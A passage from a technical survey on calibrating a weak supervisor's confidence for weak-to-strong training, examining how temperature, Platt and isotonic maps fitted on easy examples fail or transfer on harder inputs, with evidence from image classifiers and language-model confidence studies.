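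| Qwen3-8B | 95.8% | 81.0% | 0.39 → 0.52 | 1.54 → −1.38 | −2.92 | −1.68 |
| Qwen3-4B | 93.8% | 70.1% | 0.18 → 0.11 | 1.70 → −0.18 | −1.88 | −1.86 |

The intercept falls for every model, in three of the five by about the amount expected from the change in accuracy. In the other two it falls further, so the relationship between score and correctness must also have changed in some other way. For Llama-3.1-8B, the fitted curves map a raw score of 0.90 to 0.84 on GSM8K and 0.38 on GSMHard. Using the GSM8K curve on GSMHard would make the model about 46 percentage points too confident at that score.

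DeepSeek-R1-8B's raw score carries almost no information about whether an answer is correct. Its fitted slopes are so close to zero that the map gives nearly the same confidence to every answer. That confidence is close to the accuracy on the set used for the fit, so on a harder set the map would be overconfident by roughly the whole drop in accuracy.

However, the drop in accuracy does not always measure the calibration error. Afrin and Shihab give an example in which half the raw scores are 0.25 and half are 0.75, and both are calibrated on the source data. On a new dataset, the labels with a score of 0.25 are correct 75% of the time and those with a score of 0.75 only 25% of the time. The overall accuracy is still 50%, but the confidence is now wrong by 50 points on every input. They do prove that the average calibration error is at least as large as the difference between average confidence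 and accuracy.

### Scores that the easy examples never covered

Easy inputs tend to have high raw confidence, so a trusted set of easy examples may contain hardly any scores below, say, 0.90. Hard inputs often have lower scores. The map's output at those scores depends on its formula, and the trusted examples cannot show whether the formula is right there.

Suppose half of the trusted examples have a raw confidence of 0.90 and 95% of their labels are correct, while the other half have 0.99 and 98% are correct. A hard input then arrives with a raw confidence of 0.60. The usual maps give very different answers:

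| Map | Output at 0.90 (95% correct) | Output at 0.99 (98% correct) | Output at 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling, T = 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| Platt scaling, a = 0.40, b = 2.08 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

Isotonic regression has no formula to extend, so the table extends its lowest step, as is common practice. If the supervisor is right 55% of the time at a raw confidence of 0.60, temperature scaling is 6 points too confident, Platt scaling 35 and isotonic regression 40. Temperature scaling does best here, even though it fits the trusted examples worst, because its single parameter forces it to map a raw confidence of 0.5 to 0.5. A team that chose the map with the lowest log loss on the trusted examples would have chosen one of the other two.

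We have little reason to trust the shape of a Platt curve far from the data. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, warns that its S-shape can push probabilities away from the center and produce overconfidence. According to *Large-scale probabilistic predictors with and without guarantees of validity* (2015), the best calibration curve is quite often far from that shape. A check on held-out examples can reveal such a mismatch only within the range of the trusted scores, because there are no examples outside it. Importance weighting, which gives more weight to the easy examples that most resemble the hard inputs, also has no examples to reweight there.

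Unlike the difficulty term, this part of the error can occur even when a given score corresponds to the same accuracy on easy and hard inputs. Adding trusted examples that people find easy but that have low raw confidence would reduce this error, because they cover the missing scores.

### Filters that favor correct weak labels

A filter can distort the map even if every input is equally hard. Suppose it keeps a correct weak label with probability $k_1$ and a wrong one with probability $k_0$. Among the labels it keeps, the odds of being correct are multiplied by $k_1/k_0$, so the log-odds rise by $\ln(k_1/k_0)$ at every score. For example, if reviewers drop half of the wrong labels and none of the correct ones, the odds double.

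This may be hard to notice on the easy inputs of the trusted set, where doubling the odds raises 0.95 to 0.974, an error of about 2 points. But Platt scaling stores the change in its intercept and applies it at all scores. A less certain label in the pool, with a true chance of 0.65 of being correct, then gets a confidence of 0.79, which is 14 points too high. If a team has recorded which labels it dropped, it can estimate $k_1/k_0$ and subtract its logarithm from the intercept. Drawing a fresh sample of easy inputs and keeping all of them also works, as long as people can label them all.

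Si, Min and colleagues (2022) show how large the effect can become in *Re-Examining Calibration*. They resampled the answers of an older question-answering system to create sets with whatever accuracy they wanted. On a set with 90% correct answers, the best temperature was 0.47, which raises confidence. When they applied that temperature to a set with 10% correct answers, the ECE was 80.5%, compared with about 70% without correction.

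Si and colleagues chose the answers by whether they were correct, so this result shows the effect of selecting by outcome rather than the effect of moving a map from easy questions to hard ones. The selection is also more extreme than any realistic trusted set would produce, since the odds of a correct answer are 81 times higher in the first set than in the second.

### Few mistakes to learn from, or none

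When a trusted set is very easy for the supervisor, it contains few wrong labels, and a map can only learn how much to lower confidence from the wrong ones. For temperature scaling this follows from the condition for the best T. Let $z_i$ be the log-odds of the raw confidence and $q_i = \sigma(z_i/T)$ the corrected confidence. With two possible answers $z_i$ is never negative, because the supervisor picks the answer it considers more likely. Setting the derivative of the log loss to zero gives

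$$\sum_{\text{correct}} (1-q_i)\,z_i \;=\; \sum_{\text{wrong}} q_i\,z_i.$$

Correct labels lower T and wrong ones raise it, so the fitted T depends on the ratio of wrong to correct labels. *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift* (Zou, Deng and Zheng, 2023) bases a method for repairing calibration on this dependence.

If every trusted label is correct, the right-hand side is zero. The left-hand side is positive at any temperature above zero (unless every raw confidence is exactly 0.5), so no T satisfies the condition. The log loss on the trusted labels keeps falling as T approaches zero and all confidences approach 1. In practice the optimizer stops at an arbitrary limit set by its configuration, and that limit determines the map. A raw confidence of 0.90 becomes 0.988 at T = 0.5 and 0.9998 at T = 0.25. On the hard inputs from before, with 65% correct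 labels, the log loss would be 1.55 and 3.08 respectively, and it would grow without bound as T fell further.

Platt scaling has the same problem, since its intercept can grow without limit. John Platt's original version included a safeguard, which *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021) describes as a kind of label smoothing. It fits the curve to a target of (k+1)/(k+2) for correct labels instead of 1, where k is the number of correct labels. With 200 correct labels and no wrong ones, the target is 201/202, or 0.995. This gives the fit a finite solution, but the confidence on the hard inputs is still about 0.995, almost 35 percentage points too high.

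Fitting the map on a few wrong labels is not much better than fitting it on none. With 200 trusted examples and an accuracy of 97%, about six labels are wrong, and chance can easily make that two or eleven.

| Wrong labels among 200 | T | Corrected confidence | Log loss on hard inputs (65% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.990 | 1.62 |
| 6 | 0.63 | 0.970 | 1.25 |
| 11 | 0.77 | 0.945 | 1.05 |

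The corrected confidence varies by less than 5 points, which hardly matters on easy inputs, but the log loss on hard inputs changes by more than half. With a smaller trusted set, the limiting case of no wrong labels is a practical danger. At the same accuracy, 50 trusted examples have a 22% chance of containing none.

Real fits show signs of this. Afrin and Shihab fitted each map on 24 examples, and about 20% of their Platt fits had a slope of almost zero, which they attribute to very high or very low accuracy on the source task. Ma and colleagues got a negative slope for Qwen3-4B on SVAMP, a set of simple word problems of which the model solved 94%. With a negative slope, the map lowers the corrected confidence as the raw confidence rises. They had 700 examples to fit on, but the model probably answered only about 40 of them wrong.

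Ma and colleagues also found that calibration needed fewer examples on GSMHard than on GSM8K or SVAMP, because a random sample of hard questions contains more confident mistakes. They suggest sampling schemes that emphasize wrong answers. This would make the fit steadier, but it also filters the examples, with $k_0$ larger than $k_1$. Unless the team weights the examples back to their original proportions, the fit will be less noisy but underconfident. Even a very precise fit on easy inputs does not reduce the difference between $a_E$ and $a_H$.

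### When the map does transfer

A map fitted on easy examples can stay calibrated on hard ones if the supervisor's score fully reflects difficulty and the map has the right form. Under the first condition, hard inputs have lower scores, but accuracy at each score is the same for easy and hard inputs, so $a_E(s) = a_H(s)$. The map's form matters because the map must extrapolate from the high scores of easy inputs to the lower scores of hard ones.

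The simplest such case is a raw confidence that needs no correction. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) notes that Platt scaling on the log-odds can leave a calibrated score unchanged, with a = 1 and b = 0. Given enough easy examples, the fit will find those values, and they will also be right for the hard inputs. A fitted map can also help on hard inputs when the raw confidence does need correction. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) reports that a temperature fitted on ordinary photographs also improved the calibration of CLIP, a family of models that match images with text, on more difficult collections.

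A model's confidence can fall as questions get harder and still be too high on the hard ones. *Alvorada-Bench* (2025) had language models answer questions from Brazilian university entrance exams and rate their own uncertainty. The models reported more uncertainty on questions that seemed more difficult, and more than 90% of the answers with the lowest uncertainty were correct. But that 90% is an average over all the questions at that level of uncertainty. To test whether a map fitted on easy questions would transfer to hard ones, one would have to compare accuracy on easy and hard questions with the same reported uncertainty. If the models got 95% of the easy ones right and 70% of the hard ones, the average would still exceed 90% as long as more than 80% of the questions were easy.

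The average error is also zero when the trusted examples and the pool contain the same share of model-hard inputs, as the previous section showed. If the trusted examples contain a larger share, the corrected confidence is too low on average instead of too high. Suppose that 60% of the trusted examples are model-hard but only 30% of the pool is, and that at a raw confidence of 0.90 the supervisor is again right on 95% of the model-easy inputs and 65% of the model-hard ones. The map lowers 0.90 to 0.77, but 86% of the pool's labels at that raw confidence are correct. The corrected confidence is therefore 9 points too low on average, although it is still 12 points too high on the model-hard inputs.

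Ma and colleagues also tested the reverse, fitting a temperature for Llama-3.1-8B on GSMHard and using it on GSM8K. The ECE rose from 0.166 to 0.379. The temperature was 2.37, compared with 1.82 when fitted on GSM8K, so the confidence was almost certainly too low. For Qwen3-4B, a temperature fitted on GSMHard slightly reduced the ECE on GSM8K, from 0.062 to 0.051, but isotonic regression raised it to 0.304. Hard trusted examples protect against overconfidence on hard inputs, but if the pool is mostly easy for the supervisor, they can leave its confidence worse calibrated than with no correction.

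## What tests on image classifiers show

Few researchers have fitted a language model's calibration map on easy questions and applied it to hard ones, and the two sets of questions often differ in more than difficulty. Photographs allow a cleaner test because a researcher can blur a labeled image slightly or heavily without changing its label. The researcher also sets the strength of the blur before seeing the classifier's answers, so the definition of a hard image doesn't depend on the classifier's mistakes. Tens of thousands of labeled images are available for measuring accuracy.

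In the tests below, researchers fitted a calibration map on ordinary data and applied it unchanged to harder inputs. Most of these were corrupted photographs, drawings, or photographs chosen because they fool classifiers. The classifier stands in for the weak supervisor, but nobody trained a second model on its labels.

The design goes back to *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* by Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019). They trained networks on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger ones in a thousand classes) and fitted a temperature on ordinary held-out images. Then they tested them on 80 damaged versions of each test set, made with 16 kinds of corruption at five strengths. Good calibration on ordinary images usually did not carry over to damaged ones, and calibration got worse as the damage increased. Temperature scaling still helped on most of the damaged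 images, but on the worst quarter of the CIFAR-10 versions, the expected calibration error (ECE) was at least 18.0% with temperature scaling and at least 28.8% without it.

### Blending an easy map with a hard one

Zou and colleagues analyzed why a map fitted on ordinary images fails on harder ones. They define the difficulty of a set of images, d, as the number the classifier gets wrong divided by the number it gets right. The log loss that the fit minimizes is then

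$$\text{log loss} = \frac{L_{\text{correct}} + d\,L_{\text{wrong}}}{1+d},$$

where the two L's are the average losses on correctly and wrongly classified images. For ResNet-152, a network with 152 layers, the losses on correct images were mostly close to zero and those on wrong images were much larger. A larger d therefore leads to lower fitted confidence, as the previous section showed for temperature scaling.

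Zou and colleagues tested this using 25,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs, on which ResNet-152 had a d of 0.27 (79% accuracy). They selected images from these to build calibration sets with different values of d, fitted a map on each set, and measured the ECE on other ordinary photographs. The ECE was low when the calibration set's d was close to 0.27 and higher when it was very different.

A new collection of images usually has a larger d than ordinary photographs, but without labels nobody knows how much larger. Zou and colleagues propose the adaptive calibrator ensemble, which mixes two maps to avoid needing this information.

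1. Fit an easy map on all 25,000 ordinary photographs.
2. Build a hard set from the same photographs. Keep every image that the classifier gets wrong, and discard correct ones at random until there are ten wrong images for each correct one. This leaves 5,885 images, of which the classifier gets 9% right. Fit a hard map on them.
3. Run the classifier on the new images and compute its average confidence. No labels are necessary.
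4. Apply both maps to the new images and average the resulting logits, giving the easy map the weight

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{average confidence on the new images}}{\text{average confidence on the ordinary photographs}}.$$

If the classifier is as confident as usual, α is 1 and only the easy map counts. As its confidence falls, the hard map gains influence. With temperature scaling, the whole procedure amounts to using a single temperature T, where

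$$\frac{1}{T} = \frac{\alpha}{T_{\text{easy}}} + \frac{1-\alpha}{T_{\text{hard}}}.$$

For a collection of sketches, for example, α was 0.64. With that α, an easy temperature of 1.2 and a hard one of 4 (both invented) would give a blended temperature of 1.6.

The table gives the ECE of ResNet-152 on six collections, in percent.

| Test images | No correction | Temperature scaling | Blend of two temperatures |
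|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2, version C | 4.3 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| ImageNet-V2, version B | 6.2 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| ImageNet-V2, version A | 9.5 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| ImageNet-Rendition | 17.9 | 10.5 | 6.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 24.6 | 15.8 | 10.4 |
| ImageNet-Adversarial | 50.9 | 42.6 | 38.1 |

ImageNet-V2 consists of new photographs of the usual kind. The rendition set contains artistic versions of the objects, the sketch set contains black-and-white drawings, and the adversarial set contains real photographs that fool classifiers. Temperature scaling reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) on all six test sets, but the remaining error ranged from 1.7% to 42.6%. On the sketches, temperature scaling removed 36% of the ECE and the blend removed 58%. On the adversarial photographs, they removed only 16% and 25%. For these two sets, a second measure, in which gaps between confidence and accuracy cancel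 if they have opposite signs, gave almost exactly the same values as the ECE, so nearly all of the uncorrected error was overconfidence.

The three versions of ImageNet-V2 are the closest these tests come to a scale of human difficulty, because they differ in how consistently annotators matched the photographs to their classes. Agreement is strongest in version C, while version A includes many photographs with weaker agreement. After temperature scaling, the ECE was 1.7% on version C and 4.4% on version A. Results on photographs that people easily agree on therefore overstate how well calibrated a classifier is on the rest, though the difference is modest.

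The blend did not worsen calibration on ordinary photographs, where the ECE stayed at about 2%. Its weakness is that the weight α depends on the classifier's own confidence. On the adversarial photographs, α was 0.68, slightly higher than on the sketches, although the classifier was twice as overconfident on the adversarial photographs. Zou and colleagues scored the adversarial photographs on 200 classes instead of 1,000, which tends to raise confidence and may explain part of this. On both sets, other values of α would have given a lower ECE, but finding them requires labels.

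### Difficulty defined by mistakes

"Difficulty" in this analysis is just the error rate, which Zou and colleagues varied by keeping or discarding images according to whether the classifier had got them right. Their experiment with different calibration sets is therefore weak evidence about harder photographs. Like the resampled answers of Si and colleagues, it mainly shows that a fitted map follows the share of errors in its data.

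This objection applies much less to the results on the separate test collections, because the sketches and the new photographs in ImageNet-V2 are included whether or not ResNet-152 recognizes them. A temperature fitted on ordinary photographs still left an ECE of 15.8% on the sketches, so the failure doesn't depend on selecting images by outcome.

ImageNet-Adversarial is an exception because its 7,500 photographs were chosen to be hard for ResNet-50, a smaller network of the same family as ResNet-152. Some of the 50.9% must come from that selection. A comparison with DeiT, a network of a different design, supports this. After a spline map (a flexible curve made of several smooth pieces) was fitted on ordinary photographs, ResNet-152 and DeiT had similar ECEs on the sketches, 19.6% and 20.8%, but on the adversarial photographs ResNet-152 had 45.4% and DeiT had 31.4%. The sketches are therefore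 better evidence, even though the error on them is smaller.

The hard map also comes from selecting images by outcome, but here the selection serves a purpose. Keeping only about one in 37 of the correctly classified images divides the odds of a correct label by about 37 at every score. If sketches lower accuracy without otherwise changing how the score relates to correctness, the odds for sketches also need to be divided by a constant, but a smaller one. This may be why the blend helps on sketches even though it used no labeled sketches.

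### A mixed record

A transferred map is better than no correction in some cases but not in others. The table adds results from *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026), which tested classifiers of satellite and aerial images. All figures are ECE in percent, and the maps were all fitted on ordinary data.

| Study | Harder inputs | Map | No correction | With the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
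| Ovadia and colleagues | Corrupted CIFAR-10, median | Temperature | 12.7 | 4.9 |
| Ovadia and colleagues | Corrupted ImageNet, median | Temperature | 10.2 | 7.2 |
| Ovadia and colleagues | Advertising data with scrambled features, median | Temperature | 9.7 | 11.3 |
| Zou and colleagues | CIFAR-10, strongest corruption, mean | Temperature | 31.5 | 19.9 |
| Zou and colleagues | CIFAR-10, strongest corruption, mean | Spline | 31.5 | 33.8 |
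| Zou and colleagues | ImageNet, strongest corruption, mean | Temperature | 19.4 | 16.0 |
| Zou and colleagues | ImageNet, strongest corruption, mean | Spline | 19.4 | 11.5 |
| Zou and colleagues | Wildlife photographs from new cameras | Temperature | 13.6 | 4.8 |
| Lehmann and colleagues | Images under moderate cloud, networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images | Temperature | 40.0 | 40.3 |
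| Lehmann and colleagues | Images under moderate cloud, networks pretrained on everyday photographs | Temperature | 24.1 | 25.1 |

The map helps in six of the ten rows but often leaves a large error. The wildlife photographs are the most encouraging case, and they come from real cameras rather than a program that adds noise.

The spline map slightly worsened calibration on corrupted CIFAR-10. The main comparison table in Zou and colleagues suggests much greater harm, because it lists the uncorrected ECE as 19.4% for corrupted CIFAR-10 and 31.5% for ImageNet. Those two figures are almost certainly swapped. The full results in the appendix reverse them, as does *Improving model calibration with accuracy versus uncertainty optimization* (Krishnan and Tickoo, 2020), which gives 31.5% for the uncorrected network on CIFAR-10.

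Krishnan and Tickoo also show that a correction can become much less effective from one strength of corruption to the next. They chose a temperature on ordinary images using a different criterion, which favors high confidence on correct answers and low confidence on wrong ones. This temperature lowered the ECE from 23.6% to 15.0% at the fourth strength of corruption, but only from 31.5% to 27.7% at the fifth.

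The results do not settle which map transfers best. With ResNet-50, the spline had a lower error than temperature scaling on the strongest ImageNet corruptions in the table. With ResNet-152, the spline had the lower ECE at the mildest level of corruption (1.8%, against 2.5% for temperature scaling) but the higher ECE at the strongest (11.1%, against 7.7%). A team that chose between the two by their error on mild corruptions would therefore have chosen the worse one for severe corruptions.

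Zou and colleagues also found that fitting the temperature on deliberately perturbed photographs reversed the problem. The ECE was 4.4% at the strongest level of corruption but 9.3% at the mildest, where no correction would have given 6.1%.

### Newer networks

The older image networks were overconfident on ordinary photographs, so a fitted temperature lowered their confidence, and harder images required lowering it further. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent networks (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones and found that the recent ones were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. ConvNeXt was right on 86.2% of them but had an ECE of 9.4%. The older Vision Transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but better calibrated, with an ECE of 3.8%.

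Temperature scaling corrected the networks' underconfidence very well on ordinary photographs, reducing ConvNeXt's expected calibration error (ECE) to 1.6%. As images became more corrupted, accuracy fell faster than confidence. This offset the uncorrected networks' underconfidence and improved their calibration. The corrected networks had little underconfidence left to offset, so the same change pushed them toward overconfidence. At the two strongest levels of corruption, every calibration map that Hekler and colleagues tried on EVA was worse than no correction, and temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 1.8 and 3.4 percentage points.

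This is the harmful case derived in the previous section, in which a supervisor is underconfident on easy inputs and the map raises its confidence on all inputs. It also occurred without artificial corruption. The maps harmed EVA even on the new photographs of ImageNet-V2. They helped ConvNeXt on those photographs but harmed it on the adversarial ones. The older models, ResNet and the Vision Transformer, benefited on both sets.

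A team can recognize an underconfident network by a fitted T below 1. Such a network isn't necessarily a bad choice. The recent networks in this comparison had a lower ECE than the older ones, even after correction and under severe shift.

The recent networks' advantage may depend on how familiar the images are. Hekler and colleagues retrained two of these networks and two older ones on medical images, then corrupted the skin photographs among them. The ECE of all four networks rose as the corruption got stronger. Hekler and colleagues conclude that the robustness on ImageNet came from training, particularly pretraining on huge numbers of similar images, rather than from the networks' design.

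### Clouds over satellite images

Lehmann and colleagues found a case where the correction made almost no difference. They trained a simple classifier on top of each of 16 image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, without changing the encoders. They fitted the temperature on 400 clean images from each of four datasets and then added simulated clouds, sensor noise or motion blur.

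The classifiers were already well calibrated on clean images, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of about 3.5%, so the fitted temperatures were probably close to 1. Under moderate cloud (level 3 of 5), average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%, and nearly all the classifiers became overconfident, which could not have been predicted from their calibration on clean images. A temperature close to 1 barely changes confidence on any image, so it would leave most of this overconfidence uncorrected.

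Good calibration on clean images also did not help predict which classifiers would stay calibrated under cloud. Across the 16 encoders, the rank correlation between calibration on clean images and calibration under cloud was 0.07. That estimate is imprecise with so few encoders, but rank correlations also fell as noise and blur became more severe. If the same is true of language models, choosing a weak supervisor for its calibration on easy examples may be no better than choosing at random.

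Ranking predictions by confidence also became less reliable on corrupted images. On clean images, dropping the 10% of predictions with the lowest confidence improved the accuracy of the rest. This gain shrank towards zero as the corruption got worse, because many wrong predictions had high confidence. Rescaling confidence can do little about this, since it leaves the predictions in nearly the same order.

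Lehmann and colleagues found a classifier that was less overconfident under heavy cloud. It was based on a Gaussian process, which represents uncertainty about the classifier itself, and its ECE there was roughly half the usual. On clean images, however, its ECE was about three times the usual (10.8% instead of 3.6%).

### Blurred images and hard questions

These experiments are only a partial guide to a supervisor that answers hard questions, because corrupting an image makes it hard in a different way. Heavy blur removes information from the image, and the classifier's confidence often falls, but by less than its accuracy does. A hard reasoning problem can contain everything needed to solve it and look much like an easy one. The supervisor may make a mistake halfway through and still assign a high probability to its final answer.

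Trusted labels are also easier to get for hard images than for hard questions. A blurred photograph of a dog is hard for the classifier, but somebody labeled it before the blur, so a team can make hard trusted examples by damaging photographs it has already labeled. Most people would also recognize a sketch of a dog. There are few ways to make a question harder while keeping track of the right answer, although GSMHard does so by using larger numbers.

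A fitted map also depends on the error rate in language models, because this dependence follows from the log loss and not from anything about images. The size of the errors may differ, though, and blending may not succeed, because it requires average confidence to fall noticeably on hard inputs. For Llama-3.1-8B, average confidence appears to fall only from 0.99 on GSM8K to 0.97 on GSMHard, which would make α about 0.98. Even with an infinitely high temperature as the hard map, blending would raise the GSM8K temperature only from 1.82 to about 1.86, well short of the 2.37 fitted on GSMHard.

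## How language models' confidence responds to difficulty

A calibration map fitted on easy questions overestimates accuracy on hard ones most when the supervisor's confidence hardly falls as questions get harder. Psychologists call this pattern in people the hard-easy effect, and several recent studies have looked for it in language models.

In the usual experiment, people choose between two answers to a question, such as whether Finland or Zambia has more inhabitants, then give the probability, from 50% to 100%, that they chose correctly. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff reported in 1977 that people were overconfident on sets of questions where they got fewer than about 75% right, and underconfident on easier sets. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) review the explanations that followed in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) offered an influential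 one in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, arguing that random error in people's judgments is enough to produce both patterns through the regression to the mean described earlier.

Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, gives the exact condition. Let d be the share of correct answers on a test and f the average confidence. The effect is a negative covariance between accuracy and overconfidence across tests:

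$$\text{cov}(d,\, f-d) = \text{cov}(d,f) - \text{var}(d) < 0$$

This holds whenever average confidence rises by less than one point for each point of accuracy. A student who rushes through the experiment and rates confidence at random will therefore show the effect.

A perfectly calibrated person will also look overconfident on hard tests if the tests are short, because bad luck makes some of them look hard. Bad luck similarly makes examples look hard when a supervisor's own mistakes define difficulty. Someone who is right 75% of the time and always says 75% will typically score about 10 percentage points above or below 75% on a test of 20 questions. Juslin and colleagues found that the effect almost disappeared from studies of general knowledge once they corrected for this luck and for errors at the ends of the confidence scale, where a random error can go in only one direction.

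Only luck in the scores can make a supervisor look miscalibrated when it isn't. If its confidence is noisy, that confidence really is too high on hard questions, and a calibration map fitted on easy ones will be wrong there, whether or not psychologists would call the cause a bias. A good test for language models should therefore set each question's difficulty in advance and measure accuracy with little noise.

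### Eleven models and a test built from life tables

Michael and colleagues designed such a test for *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. They compared five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, with six ordinary chat models. Each model gave a probability that its answer was correct. The table shows accuracy and average confidence for three models on four existing question sets.

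| Questions | Llama-3.1-8B (accuracy / confidence) | GPT-4o (accuracy / confidence) | DeepSeek-R1 (accuracy / confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ, science | 91% / 95% | 97% / 92% | 98% / 93% |
| SAT, reading comprehension | 84% / 86% | 93% / 79% | 94% / 87% |
| BoolQ, true-or-false trivia | 69% / 86% | 85% / 93% | 85% / 96% |
| LSAT, logic puzzles | 34% / 89% | 36% / 86% | 95% / 100% |

Llama's accuracy was 57 points lower on the logic puzzles than on the science questions, but its confidence was only 6 points lower. GPT-4o got nearly all the reading questions right and most of the puzzles wrong, yet it was more confident on the puzzles. A calibration map fitted on the reading questions would raise GPT-4o's confidence by the same amount on both sets. The puzzles were easy for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model.

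Gaps of 50 points are too large to be due to chance, even though only 86 puzzles remained after Michael and colleagues cleaned the data. But difficulty may not be the only cause, because the four sets also differ in subject and format. A fifth set differs even more, since in it the models judged answers that somebody else had supplied.

The sixth set, LifeEval, keeps the question the same and changes only its difficulty. The model learns a person's sex and the age the person has already reached, guesses the age at death, and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables supply the correct probability. For a guess of k years and a margin of r years, it is

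$$p = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\, q_i,$$

where $S_i$ is the chance that the person survives to age i and $q_i$ is the chance that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. There is no luck in this score, because it is a probability rather than a count of right answers. Difficulty is 1 minus the probability that the best possible guess would have, which is known before any model answers.

With a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but their guesses had a 9.6% chance of being right. With a margin of 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the true chance was 92.0%. So the true chance rose by 82 percentage points from the hardest questions to the easiest, while confidence rose by 46.

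For each model, Michael and colleagues also fitted a line that predicts overconfidence from difficulty. If the guesses are close to the best possible, a slope of 0 means that confidence falls as fast as accuracy, and a slope of 1 means that confidence doesn't fall at all. The average slope was 0.73 for the chat models and 0.17 for the reasoning models. The slope was almost exactly 1 for Claude Haiku 3, 0.94 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.05 for DeepSeek-R1. But Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the study counts as a chat model, had a slope of only 0.19.

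The slopes differ mainly because the models' confidence differs. Most of the models guessed about equally well. Claude Haiku 3 scored 53.0% on average and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 53.8%, but Haiku's average confidence was 79.8% and Gemini's was 53.4%. A team that picks a small chat model as its weak supervisor because it is cheap may get labels almost as good as a reasoning model's on some tasks, but with confidence that hardly responds to difficulty.

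Some of the models may have memorized the life tables. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4, one of the eleven models, check all the answers for memorized values, including its own. It found strong signs in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and half of those from o3. Among answers without any signs of memorization, the average slopes were almost unchanged, at 0.20 for reasoning models and 0.73 for chat models. But only 35 to 45 such answers were left for each of those three models, and o3's slope rose from 0.19 to 0.41. Claude Sonnet 3.7 is better evidence that a slope can be low without memorization, because only one of its answers showed strong signs, and its slope on the 692 answers without any signs was 0.18. Claude Sonnet 4 had a slope of 0.26 on such answers, but it was judging itself.

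LifeEval probably makes difficulty easier to notice than most tasks do, because the question states the margin. A mathematics problem usually has no similar indication of how hard it is. The uncertainty also differs in kind, because nobody can predict a stranger's death to within a year, whereas weak-to-strong training is meant for questions that the strong model could answer and the weak one can't.

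### The same easy questions, two different maps

The LifeEval averages can illustrate how much depends on the form of the map. The following calculation, which is not a result of the study, treats every answer as if it had the average confidence for its margin. It fits maps only on the easiest questions, where a confidence of 80.5% should become 92.0%.

The log-odds of 80.5% are 1.42 and those of 92.0% are 2.44. One map could add the difference, 1.02, to the log-odds of every answer. Another could multiply all log-odds by 2.44/1.42 = 1.72, which is temperature scaling with T = 0.58. Both give perfect calibration on the easiest questions.

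| Map | Slope a | Intercept b | Easiest questions (true chance 92%) | Hardest questions (true chance 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 | 0 | 81% | 34% |
| Shift only | 1 | 1.02 | 92% | 59% |
| Temperature only | 1.72 | 0 | 92% | 24% |
| Fitted on both groups | 2.26 | −0.76 | 92% | 10% |

The shift raises overconfidence on the hardest questions from 25 to 50 points. The temperature reduces it to 15 points. Multiplying the log-odds moves confidence away from 50%, and the models' confidence on these questions was already below 50%, so the temperature lowers it further.

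When there are only two possible answers, however, confidence is never below 50%, so a temperature below 1 raises it on every question. This temperature would raise a hard label's raw confidence from 60% to 67%, and the shift would raise it to 81%.

In the last row, confidence was lower on the hardest questions than on the easiest, so one Platt curve can correct both averages. This would be impossible if easy and hard questions had the same scores. But the average for the easiest questions fixes only one point on the curve, and many combinations of slope and intercept give a curve through that point. The easy scores would vary somewhat, which would help determine the slope, but only over a narrow range. A few labeled hard questions would determine the curve much better.

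### School, college and expert questions

In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) used exam questions in physics, chemistry and biology at three levels. The high-school and college questions came from MMLU, and the expert ones came from GPQA, a set written by people who hold or are studying for a PhD. The levels were therefore fixed in advance, but they reflect difficulty for humans, which is only a rough guide to difficulty for models.

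Xu and colleagues tested three models and measured confidence in several ways. The table gives results averaged over the three subjects for Llama-3-70B, the only model with all three measures shown.

| Level | Accuracy | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, token probability | ECE, answer-free estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 72% | 17% | 11% | 14% |
| College | 66% | 21% | 16% | 13% |
| Expert | 40% | 43% | 23% | 17% |

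(The accuracy is for the prompt that asked for stated confidence. It differs by up to 3 points for the others.)

The error in stated confidence more than doubled from high school to expert level. In physics, accuracy fell from 60% to 35%, while average confidence fell only from about 88% to 82% if the model was overconfident throughout. Xu and colleagues concluded that the models were less sensitive to difficulty than people in an older psychology experiment, though those people had answered different questions.

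For the answer-free estimate, the model reads ten questions and predicts how many it can answer correctly, without answering them. It gives its answers in response to a separate prompt. The estimate helped most on expert questions, but on college biology, where the model was right 90% of the time, it raised the ECE from 1.4% to 17.1%, probably because confidence was now too low. It is also a single number for all ten questions, so a team cannot use it to decide which of the ten labels to trust.

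Stated confidence also depends on the prompt. When Xu and colleagues told the models to answer as an expert or as a layman, confidence changed but accuracy stayed about the same. A calibration map fitted under one prompt may therefore be wrong under another, even on equally hard questions.

Asking models to rate a question's difficulty does not seem to help much either. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an experiment with a graduate economics exam, models rated the hardest tasks as hard, but below that level their ratings had little relation to how often they succeeded. A misleading detail did the most harm on problems the models had rated as easy.

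### Stated confidence and token probabilities

Most of these results concern stated confidence, which the model writes as part of its answer. Weak-to-strong training usually uses the probabilities from which the model chooses its answer, as Burns and colleagues did with their supervisors' class probabilities. Findings about one kind of confidence may not hold for the other.

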